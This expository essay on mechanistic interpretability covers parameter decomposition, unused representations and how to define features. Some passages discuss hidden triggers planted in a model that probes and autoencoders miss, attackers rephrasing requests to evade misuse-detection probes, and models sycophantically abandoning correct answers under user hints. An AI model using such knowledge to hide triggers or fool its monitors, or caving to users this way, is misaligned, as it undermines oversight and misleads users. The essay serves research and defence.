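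This is probably because the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. An account of what an MLP computes shouldn't depend on errors that researchers introduced elsewhere, so VPD's stability counts in its favour. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because VPD's training already includes many kinds of partial removal and covered about 13 billion tokens, while each transcoder was trained on 500 million.

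VPD also tends not to split its parts more finely when more subcomponents are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their entries. Of a smaller transcoder's entries, 57% had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

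However, Bushnaq and colleagues got different subcomponents from different training runs. When they matched each subcomponent's read direction $V$ with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52. For write directions $U$, it was 0.48. Both figures are well above the 0.13 for untrained subcomponents, but single-layer transcoders with standard training reached 0.81. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent can meet the definition without belonging to a unique set of mechanisms in the network.

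### Active but not needed

One subcomponent clearly shows the difference between being active and being used. It is part of the second layer's query matrix, which helps determine which positions the layer attends to. It responds strongly to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", so a probe could easily detect these verbs from its activity. But its causal importance is usually high only in phrases such as "it is" and "there is". In "he was excited", for example, it is strongly active, but the model doesn't need it.

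The reason is that attention multiplies queries by keys. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between tokens, a query piece $q$ at position $t$ and a key piece $k$ at an earlier position $s$ add

$$(V_q \cdot a_t)\,(U_q \cdot U_k)\,(V_k \cdot a_s)$$

to an attention score. Suppose the query piece reads 4 at the verb and $U_q \cdot U_k$ is 1. If the key piece reads 3 at "it", the pair adds 12 to the score. If it reads 0 at "he", the pair adds nothing, however strongly the query piece responds to the verb.

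Bushnaq and colleagues found two key pieces that match this query piece. One responds to "it", and the other most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The match is crude, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The query piece has substantial weights in two attention heads, so an analysis that treated heads as the units would have divided this mechanism between them.

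### Predicting "her"

A fuller example follows a prediction from the input to the output. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for this prediction alone, again with an adversary. This left 150 subcomponents, whose strongest contributions follow two routes:

- At "princess", pieces of the first layer's MLP respond to the word and write information associated with women. Attention in the last layer copies this information to the position of "lost", where another piece raises the score of "her". Removing that last piece from the original model makes "his" the top prediction.
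- At "lost", pieces of the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

The individual pieces are less specialized than this summary suggests. The query and key pieces that copy the information are needed on almost every token, so they seem to be part of a general mechanism for attending to the previous word. One of the MLP pieces that responds to women's names also responds to other things, perhaps scientific text in particular.

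Without the adversary, the same procedure kept only six subcomponents, almost exactly the main pieces of these two routes. Running the model with the importance values of these six as masks raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. The six also produced the right pronoun after "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose how far to switch on everything else, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her" on their own, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else.

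The 150 components are also not a complete explanation. They gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack and 1.000 with everything else off. The procedure rewards a high probability for "her", so it can't explain why the model assigns it 0.586.

The sentence about a prince produced a similar set of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the set for the princess sentence. A second set, found without the adversary, had only six. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text points to a woman.

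Another prompt gives some evidence that testing with an adversary shows what the original model relies on. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output pieces of the second layer's attention from the original model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the set of subcomponents found for this prediction makes no difference if everything outside the set is off. If an adversary controls everything outside the set, the removal lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

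### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent is a mechanism, changing its weights should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face by predicting "o" after an opening character such as ":". Changing how the model handles every ":" wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses. But the third layer's MLP has several subcomponents that respond to these characters mainly when they begin an emoticon.

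They picked one of these subcomponents, left its read direction $V$ alone and replaced its write direction $U$ with

$$-\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert},$$

where $u_o$ is the unembedding matrix's direction for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is there because $V \cdot a$ is negative when this subcomponent is active. If $V \cdot a$ is −10 and $\alpha$ is 3, for example, the edited piece adds 30 units in the direction of "o".

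The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small learned corrections to the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, the adapter did better on both. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own small group of subcomponents. So the edit shows that the apparent meaning of reading and writing directions can be correct, but not how often it is.

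### Decomposing a model for chosen inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, even at this size. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the subcomponents that the model needs for chosen inputs.

Training a decomposition only on those inputs isn't enough. Suppose that all the chosen inputs have the activation (1, 0). A piece that reads the direction (1, 0) and a piece that reads (1, 5) both give 1, so the training data doesn't favour either. On another input with the activation (0, 1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. Removing the second piece could therefore disrupt text unrelated to the chosen inputs.

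Vigouroux and Sharkey train on the chosen inputs and on ordinary text together. On ordinary text, each weight matrix's remainder (whatever its subcomponents leave out) is always fully on. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any part of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. The penalty on needed subcomponents applies to both kinds of text, which discourages subcomponents that interfere with the processing of ordinary text.

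They first used this method on the same four-layer model, with only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually continue with "np" and "pd". Two training runs found very similar subcomponents, especially in their read directions, so the differences between runs may be smaller when the task is narrow. Decomposing both prompts jointly gave 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them strongly matched a subcomponent found by decomposing at least one of the prompts on its own.

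Vigouroux and Sharkey used about 7% of the full decomposition's computation to find 1,638 subcomponents for a broader target, CSS, the language that styles web pages. A model made of these subcomponents alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language they tried. One subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. The model apparently uses different weights for similar-looking patterns in different contexts, which a label such as "indentation" would hide.

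Their strongest evidence comes from a 12-layer model, in which they found 248 subcomponents for the same two import prompts. Removing the ones specific to these prompts stopped the model from predicting either abbreviation, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, with some rescaling. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions elsewhere barely changed. This is a stricter test than removal because the decomposition is not trained to survive such a swap. However, they tried it on only these two pairs, and such short memorised phrases are an easy case.

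When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two prompts, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects on ordinary text. Christensen and Smith also trained only on their chosen sentences, in GPT-2, but reported narrow effects. They used a different model and extra safeguards, but they also checked for side effects on only 100 short facts, whereas Vigouroux and Sharkey used more than 100,000 tokens of varied text.

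Sharkey also worked on the full decomposition, so these results aren't an independent replication. Redundancy is still a problem, because if two mechanisms do the same job, the method can keep one and leave the other in the remainder, where researchers wouldn't look for it.

### How much robustness to demand

The adversary makes it harder to dismiss a part of the model as unneeded, but doesn't determine how hard that should be. A test that requires too little robustness accepts spurious components like those of the lookup table, while one that requires too much rejects sensible components because of interference from inactive circuits.

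Bushnaq and colleagues' practical answer depends on which removals researchers want to perform, and they illustrate it with a model edit. Suppose somebody wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes the subcomponents needed only for biology. It matters if this changes the model's behaviour on many other subjects, because an ordinary edit could then go wrong. It doesn't matter much if a specially constructed combination of removals would cause trouble on some unrelated input, because the biology subcomponents weren't selected to exploit the interference on that input.

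By this standard, VPD's failures under attack are a concern. The adversary had to use the same settings for 128 texts, so interference that varied independently from text to text would mostly have averaged out. The very large divergences after 160 steps are therefore probably due at least partly to systematic faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

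This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between used and unused circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that inactive circuits "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output, because some rare combination of removals would reveal their influence. Leaving them out gives a much shorter description that is right in almost every case.

The causal importance values can make the division between needed and unneeded subcomponents look sharper than it is. By the end of training, the importance penalty uses the exponent $p = 0.4$, so an importance of 0.5 receives a penalty of $0.5^{0.4} \approx 0.76$ times the penalty for an importance of 1. Training therefore favours values near 0 or 1, whether or not the network has such a clear division. The count of 205 needed subcomponents per position also depends on the strength of the penalty, since a weaker penalty would leave more subcomponents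 marked as needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing these nearly binary values with a cut-off for each subcomponent, which would be the level of accuracy at which a description must include it. A rough description of a prediction might then need a handful of subcomponents, and an exact one might need thousands. Even an exact description would leave out the disconnected "blue" neuron.

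## Representations unused on the inputs studied

The "blue" neuron can't affect the output on any input, because its outgoing weights are zero. Most experiments that find no effect show only that changing a part of the network made no difference on the inputs the researchers tried, with the weights the network had at the time.

Each of the four small networks below contains a quantity that can go unused, and the reason differs between networks. The output always depends on $x$ as well.

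| Kind of non-use | Quantity | Output | When the quantity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | $b$, whether the text mentions blue | $x + 0 \cdot b$ | Never |
| Rare trigger | $s$, how many of three trigger words the text contains | $x + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2)$ | When $s = 3$ |
| Suppressed | $a$, which a later part subtracts again if $k = 1$ | $x + a - ka$ | When $k = 0$ |
| Taken up later | $z$ | $x + wz$, with $w = 0$ | After training changes $w$ |

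Suppose that no sampled text contains more than one trigger word and $k$ is 1 for all of them. All four quantities can still vary from text to text, so a probe could read them, but removing any one of them doesn't change the output. By-product directions and the curve that a network ignores are also examples of the first kind, provided that they don't matter on any other input.

### Detectors for rare triggers

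When a text contains one trigger word, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2)$ is 0. Removing $s$ or changing it slightly has no effect, so ablations and derivatives give the same result for $s$ as for $b$. When all three words are present, removing $s$ lowers the output by 10.

Averaging can make $s$ look unimportant even if the sample includes the trigger. If one text in a million contains all three words, the average squared derivative of the output with respect to $s$ is $10^2 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0001$, compared with 1 for $x$. A ranking by sensitivity would put $s$ close to the bottom.

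Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, has real triggers of this kind, which are harmless and which its developers planted in the training data for research. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies three Latin words that make the 8-billion-parameter model continue an English text in French 98.9% of the time. Reversing the order of the words lowers the success rate to 69.8%, but every other order works at least 96% of the time, so a count of trigger words is a reasonable simplified model of the detector.

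Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the text, and the MLP in the last layer turns the result into higher logits for French words. In many of the layers between, probes that detect ordinary French classify the triggered text as English, although the signal for French has to pass through the last position. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural direction for French. They also report that the natural direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so it is safer to say only that the probes did not detect the signal.

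A sparse autoencoder can miss such a signal too if its training data doesn't contain the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on the same model to imitate an auditor who suspects a hidden trigger but doesn't know what it is. In layer 15, steering along one autoencoder feature made 91% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. But when they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the trigger worked only 16% of the time, even before they ablated any features. The autoencoder had a feature for French but had lost most of the trigger's signal. In layer 26, the autoencoder kept at least some of the signal, since ablating features there lowered the trigger's success rate from 75% to 39%.

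Including the trigger in the training data made it easy to detect, but many of the features that detected it didn't control the switch to French. One feature in the attention output of layer 15 separated triggered text from other text perfectly, yet steering along it produced French only 1% of the time. Ablating the selected features in that output didn't reduce the rate of French, whereas ablating those selected in the same layer's residual stream lowered it from 82% to 3%. So even on triggered inputs, the model can switch to French without some of the features that detect the trigger.

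The rest of the route may be active on ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the attention heads that the triggers activate also represent the output language in ordinary text. An ablation study run on inputs without the trigger could therefore identify much of the route but miss the part that makes it dangerous.

Parameter decomposition has the same limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average importance reaches one in a million, so one that is fully needed at only one token in ten million would fall below the threshold. If the trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition, the weights that detect it may end up in the remainder, along with those of the "blue" neuron.

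### Contributions that later parts suppress

In the third network, $a$ can be large and still have no effect on the output, because a later part subtracts it whenever $k$ is 1. Some parts of language models do something similar.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

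Whether the model uses the prediction of "love" depends on how much of it remains after the head suppresses it. Suppose earlier parts add 3 to the logit of "love" and the head subtracts 2. The prediction then has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. Only complete suppression would bring the total effect to zero. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a prediction or how strongly, so their results don't show how often suppression is complete.

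A suppressed contribution can return when something disables the part that suppresses it. Suppression also weakens when researchers ablate the heads it opposes, and this weakening explained 39% of GPT-2's self-repair in the task about two people. Methods that look only for parts that promote the right answer may miss the suppressing heads.

The distinction that Bushnaq and colleagues draw between a subcomponent's activation and its causal importance allows for suppression. For the subcomponent $UV^\top$, the activation is

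$$\lVert U \rVert\,(V \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the vector that its weight matrix receives. The length of $U$ is included because doubling $V$ and halving $U$ would leave the subcomponent unchanged, so $V \cdot h$ alone has no fixed scale. If $V \cdot h$ is 2 and $U$ has length 5, the activation is 10. This is a local measure, which we can calculate without knowing anything about later layers. Causal importance isn't local, because later parts can suppress the effect of a subcomponent that interacts strongly with its input.

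With $k = 1$, the third network works like the earlier erasure network. The subcomponent that writes $a$ could have an activation of 10 but has an importance of 0, while the suppressing part has an importance of 1. This description of the network is slightly odd because, if we keep only the parts marked as needed, we keep one whose function is to cancel something that is no longer there.

The activation is still worth knowing because it shows that the network computes $a$ on this input. A researcher explaining a single prediction can leave $a$ out, but needs to include it when studying what might happen if the suppressing part failed.

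### Representations taken up by further training

The quantity $z$ in the fourth network has no effect until training changes $w$. Suppose that $x$ and $z$ are both 1 and the network should now output 2. With $w = 0$ it outputs 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$(1 - 2) \times z = -1,$$

so gradient descent raises $w$. A single step with a learning rate of 1 makes the output correct.

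If the weight that computes $z$ were also zero, the derivatives with respect to both weights would be zero, and gradient descent would change neither. Information that a network already computes is therefore easier for further training to use, even if nothing has used it so far. But before that training, $z$ is in the same position as $b$, and no experiment on the original network's behaviour could show which of them a later developer will need.

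Early evidence on real models suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, and the same heads alone recovered 88 to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions. Training two of these versions on arithmetic raised their accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. These two had larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original one. The original circuit was already in use before fine-tuning, so this isn't a case of training taking up something unused.

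In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues found something close to an unused representation while studying backtracking, in which a model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on texts written by a version trained to reason, and computed a direction from the base model's activations shortly before the backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. A direction computed from the reasoning model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the one from the base model.

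This shows that the base model didn't use the direction for backtracking, but the model may have used it for something else. The direction is also active in many contexts and poorly predicts when the reasoning model will backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together cause backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model.

In other cases, training may only change which inputs activate a mechanism. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. The base Llama-3.1-8B model began to do this in chat format after fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints. Resetting eight attention heads that the researchers had identified in Meta's chat version of the model reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers.

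The heads seemed unused before fine-tuning partly because of the inputs tested, not only because the models needed further training. Most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already followed hints in plain text. They seemed not to in chat format largely because they rarely gave a correct answer there even without a hint. Putting eight ordinary chat turns before the question also raised the rate at which Llama's base model gave in, from 22% to 69% on a selected set of questions, without any training.

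Other studies find larger changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that attention heads that were negligible in the base model became critical for reasoning when the model was trained on mathematics. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of activations largely undisturbed but substantially changed which features were active in an autoencoder trained beforehand. Whether fine-tuning appears to have reused a representation can therefore depend on what researchers compare, such as overall geometry or individual features.

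### What each definition counts

The definitions mostly give the same result for $b$, but they differ on suppression, and some yield no meaningful result without the right inputs. In the table, the sample contains no trigger and $k$ is always 1, unless stated otherwise.

| Quantity | Variable in an algorithm | Ablation | Direction that later layers respond to | Parameter component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
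| $b$ | No, if every variable must affect the output | No | No | Not needed |
| $s$ | Not really tested | No | No | Not needed |
| $s$, trigger included | Yes | Yes, on triggered inputs | Yes, but the average may be tiny | Needed on triggered inputs |
| $a$ | Not really tested | No by total effect, yes by direct effect | Yes at the suppressing part, no at the output | Not needed, but the suppressing part is |
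| $a$, with $k = 0$ included | Yes | Yes, where $k = 0$ | Yes | Needed where $k = 0$ |
| $z$ before further training | No, like $b$ | No | No | Not needed |
| $z$ after further training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needed |

On these inputs, the interchange test can't distinguish $s$ from other parts of the network that have no effect. Suppose the proposed algorithm has a variable for the number of trigger words. It predicts that swapping this number between two texts with at most one trigger word won't change the output. Swapping $s$ between those texts never changes the network's output, so $s$ scores 100%, but $b$ and every other part without an effect would score 100% as well.

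Causal abstraction excludes the "blue" neuron only if researchers require every variable in the algorithm to affect the output. Otherwise, the algorithm could contain a variable for "blue" that affects nothing, and the neuron would match it perfectly.

### This input, training inputs and possible inputs

Many disagreements about whether a representation is used come from mixing up three claims:

- The network uses it on this input.
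- The network uses it on some training input.
- The network would use it on some possible input.

The claim about one input is the right one for explaining a particular prediction. It doesn't give a stable list of the network's features, because $s$ would be on the list only when the input contains the trigger.

Including all training inputs solves this problem. Gaperon's trigger detector would count, because its developers put the trigger in the training data. But the rule leaves out parts that matter only on unfamiliar inputs, such as a new kind of jailbreak, and it still needs a threshold. Suppose a part adds 0.001 to one token's logit. If the two highest logits are within 0.001 of each other at one position in 10,000, a trillion tokens of training text contain 100 million such positions. The part would probably determine the top prediction at some of them.

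If we allowed every possible input, almost every part would count. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, which gives about $10^{2407}$ different inputs of full length. Nearly all are gibberish, but for any given tiny effect, at least one very likely produces a near-tie that the effect could tip. We could safely exclude only parts whose effect is exactly zero on every input, such as $b$.

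We could require a large effect instead, but we would then need to know the largest effect a part has on any possible input, and nobody can search every input to a language model. Counting effects on every possible *activation* would be even more permissive, since that would include the dormant directions that only an intervention switches on.

A workable claim about whether a representation is used has to specify a set of inputs, and the right set depends on who chooses the model's inputs. Ordinary text may be enough for studying grammar, but it isn't enough for defending a model against attackers, who look for inputs that the sample left out.

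### Monitoring with information the model may not use

People who monitor models have good reason to be impatient with these distinctions. A probe that reliably detects dangerous requests is useful whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe detects. On this view, refusing to call that information a feature is only a choice of terminology.

A probe that monitors Google DeepMind's Gemini models for misuse doesn't need to show how Gemini arrives at its answer, because its job is to classify what the user wrote. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as prompting a Gemini model to classify the request, and used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute because they read activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. Google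 DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in the public product.

The objection is correct that calling the information "decodable" instead of "a feature" doesn't change the probe's error rate. But a probe that tracks information the model doesn't use supports fewer conclusions, and the difference matters when conditions change.

Suppose a model decides whether to help with a request based on $u$, whether the request is harmful, while a probe reads $v$, whether the request contains alarming words. If $u$ and $v$ agree on 95% of the training prompts, the probe will look good in testing. But an attacker can rephrase a harmful request to change $v$ without changing $u$, and the probe will miss the request while the model behaves as before. Further training could also remove $v$ without affecting the model's behaviour. Removing $u$ would change that behaviour, although a model could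 still encode $u$ in a new form that an existing probe can't read.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found signs of this confusion between harm and its appearance. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions with further training. The probes still worked, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These false alarms don't prove that the models make no use of the information the probes detect, since the models may also treat prompts with alarming words as harmful. Testing whether the models use that information would require an intervention.

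In work by Kramár and colleagues, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. Even the improved probes didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. Showing that Gemini uses the information the probes detect wouldn't guarantee better results, but it would give some reason to expect that hiding the information from a probe also changes what Gemini does.

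A good probe also doesn't automatically provide a way to correct the model. A standard linear probe for two classes has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the classes' average activations and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out, $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ are different objects. Suppose the classes differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, with independent variances of 1 and 4. The probe's weights are 1 and 0.25, because it relies less on the noisier coordinate, while the actual difference between the classes is (1, 1). Steering along the probe's weights would mostly change the first coordinate, even if later layers use both equally.

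In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), activations contained information about when a model would fail on medical questions, but steering didn't correct the errors, and the probe's confidence was unrelated to the effect of steering. Erasing the information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the failure of steering didn't mean that the model made no use of it. The paper proposes that the signal can still help decide when the model should decline to answer, which works as long as the signal keeps predicting errors.

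## Whether these definitions are circular

A company can monitor its model with a probe and never decide what a feature is. Anyone who wants to explain how the model works does have to decide, and definitions by use invite the objection that they are circular. This can mean four different things:

- Definition: a feature is whatever later mechanisms use, and a mechanism is an operation on features.
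- Hypothesis: researchers propose a variable, train an alignment map to fit it, and then report that it fits.
- Procedure: researchers need features to find circuits, and they need circuits to choose the right features.
- Optimisation: training shapes parameter components to survive ablations, and researchers then cite the ablations as evidence for the components.

### Features and mechanisms defined by each other

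Published definitions that are not circular by themselves can easily become circular when combined. Braun and colleagues define features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. Barez and colleagues include a model's representational units among the parts of a mechanism, and they describe mechanisms as circuits, whose nodes can be features. A reader who took "feature" from the first paper and "mechanism" from the second would be defining each term by the other, and would learn nothing about either.

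Suppose our only rule is that a quantity is a feature if some later mechanism turns it into another feature. A network has an input $x$ and two chains that do the same arithmetic:

$$x \to h_1 = 2x \to h_2 = h_1 + 1 \to y = 3h_2$$

$$x \to d_1 = 2x \to d_2 = d_1 + 1 \to d_3 = 3d_2$$

Here $y$ is the output, and nothing uses $d_3$. The second chain affects only itself, so it shouldn't contain any features. The rule correctly disqualifies $d_3$, which has no later use, and therefore $d_2$ and $d_1$. But nothing inside the network uses $y$ either, so the same reasoning disqualifies $y$, $h_2$ and $h_1$, leaving the network with no features. If we relax the rule so that a quantity only has to affect some later quantity, then $d_1$ and $d_2$ qualify as features along with $h_1$ and $h_2$.

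Circularity is a bigger problem in networks with loops. If two quantities do nothing except update each other at every step, we can call both of them features, or neither, without breaking the original rule.

The way out is to start from the output. We stipulate that the output counts as used, and that anything which changes a used quantity is itself used. This is an ordinary recursive definition, like that of an ancestor: your parents are ancestors of yours, and so are the parents of any ancestor. Now $h_1$ and $h_2$ qualify, while $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ and the isolated loop do not. (The recursion also admits a quantity that a later part always erases, which a test of total effects would leave out. That is a choice between two clear definitions and not a circle.)

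The definition needs some standard of simplicity, as well as a causal model that reproduces the network's behaviour. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, we can add a variable that contributes nothing to the output and the model will be as faithful as before. We can also describe any network with a single hidden variable that computes the whole output in one step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that without a standard of simplicity, the network would already be a causal model of itself, and it would be unclear why anyone should want a more complicated one.

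These definitions can be anchored to something narrower than the model's whole output. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) ties a part's function to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, we can explain how a factory produces refrigerators by describing what each assembly line can do and how the lines fit together. A part has a function, relative to such an analysis, if it can do something that the analysis uses to explain the capacity. In a language model, the capacity might be choosing the right pronoun. A piece of the weights that writes information about women could then have a function relative to that capacity but none relative to the capacity to close brackets.

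These definitions aren't circular, because we can identify a capacity from behaviour before we know any features. Similarly, Williams and colleagues note that philosophers' accounts of how scientists discover mechanisms usually begin with the phenomenon that needs explaining. Cummins's analysis also has to break the capacity into simpler ones, so a single variable that computes the whole capacity wouldn't explain it.

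On Cummins's account, a part's function doesn't depend on how the part got there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees that the main aim is to explain what a system can do now, but suggests that adding a requirement about the parts' history might resolve some difficulties. For a neural network, the relevant history is training, so such a requirement would exclude the readable autoencoder entries that Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

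### Defining all the roles at once

An anchor shows which quantities matter, but we may still have no way to describe each one except by its relations to the others. David Lewis, whose theory of causation underlies most ablation studies, had a general method for such cases. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective says that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. He never says who the three are, and he describes each of them partly through dealings with the other two. But if the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, we know who X, Y and Z are.

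To turn this into a definition, we write the theory as one long sentence and replace its new terms with variables. The result, $T[x_1, \ldots, x_n]$, contains only words that we already understood. The new terms $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ then stand for whatever fits:

$$(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \text{the one } (x_1, \ldots, x_n) \text{ such that } T[x_1, \ldots, x_n].$$

The definitions are not circular, because none of the new terms appears on the right-hand side of the definitions. For a network, we can define features and mechanisms together using terms we already understand, such as "input", "output", "weight" and "layer".

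Lewis doesn't think every circle of definitions is a mistake. We could define red as the property that causes sensations of red, and the sensation of red as the state that red things cause. Both definitions could be correct, although nobody could learn what both terms mean from this pair alone. Likewise, "features activate mechanisms" and "mechanisms operate on features" could both be true of a network, but we would need some other way to learn what "feature" and "mechanism" mean.

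The method requires exactly one set of things to fit the theory. If the detective's story were true of two different trios, Lewis would say that "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. Take the toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, whose output is the third value plus twice the second. Suppose our theory is that there is a direction F in the hidden layer, and that giving F its value from another input produces that input's output. The third neuron fits this description, but so does the dormant diagonal of the first two neurons, so "F" names nothing by Lewis's standard.

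Lewis observes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things but more likely to fit none. We could strengthen our theory by requiring F to be a single neuron, and then only the third neuron would fit. But nothing would fit in the network that stores its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, because neither of its neurons holds an input by itself.

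Lewis allows for small errors. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when Y really went at 11:37, the names still refer to the three people who come closest to fitting the story, provided they come close enough and no other three come equally close. Interpretability researchers need this allowance because no proposed algorithm fits a language model exactly. The allowance doesn't help when two candidates fit equally well.

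Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that a good scientific theory would fit only one set of things, so he was willing to treat the others as failures. He conceded that we couldn't afford this if multiple fits were inevitable. (He had no objection to a theory that *could* be true of different things. It's no problem if another network runs the same algorithm with other neurons.)

The hope looks less reasonable for neural networks, because researchers found so many perfect fits in tiny networks trained on XOR. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also notes that one can change the basis of any hidden variable, and adjust the functions accordingly, without making the causal model less faithful. Some of these alternatives are harmless, such as doubling a variable and halving the weight applied to it, which only changes the units. But the third neuron and the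 dormant diagonal are competing accounts of where the signal travels.

Part of the remedy is to define features using more terms that are already understood. Lewis warns that anybody who defines theoretical terms using only words for observations will probably find that several sets of things fit the definition. Researchers who describe features only by their effect on outputs face much the same problem. To narrow the choice, they can also mention layers, attention heads, weights and the activations that occur on ordinary inputs, but they have to justify each addition, as the dispute over dormant directions showed.

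### Interventions already involve causes

There is another possible circle in the word "used". To find out whether a quantity is used, we intervene on it, and intervening is itself a kind of causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out a reply by the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether $X$ causes $Y$, an intervention has to meet four conditions:

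1. It alone determines the value of $X$, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. It doesn't affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
3. It doesn't itself result from anything that affects $Y$ by such a route.
4. It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, except those that lie on the path through $X$.

These conditions use causal terms, so Woodward can't reduce causation to something non-causal. But we can check them without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$, then change $X$ and learn something new from what happens to $Y$. The account also conflicts with other theories of causation, so it isn't empty. For example, it implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, while theories that require a transfer of energy imply that it can't.

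This reply works unusually well for neural networks, because overwriting an activation stops it from depending on earlier layers, and the code that overwrites it doesn't depend on anything in the network. It is harder to ensure that the intervention affects the output only through the variable being tested. A swap along the diagonal between an ignored coordinate and a dormant one fails this condition as an intervention on the ignored coordinate, because it reaches the output through the dormant one, but it is a good intervention on the diagonal. Woodward's conditions are therefore useful for testing a variable once we have chosen it, but not for deciding which variables to choose.

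Under the philosopher Carl Craver's mutual manipulability account, a part belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. Serban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, attribute the account's popularity partly to how well it seems to fit experimental practice in the life sciences.

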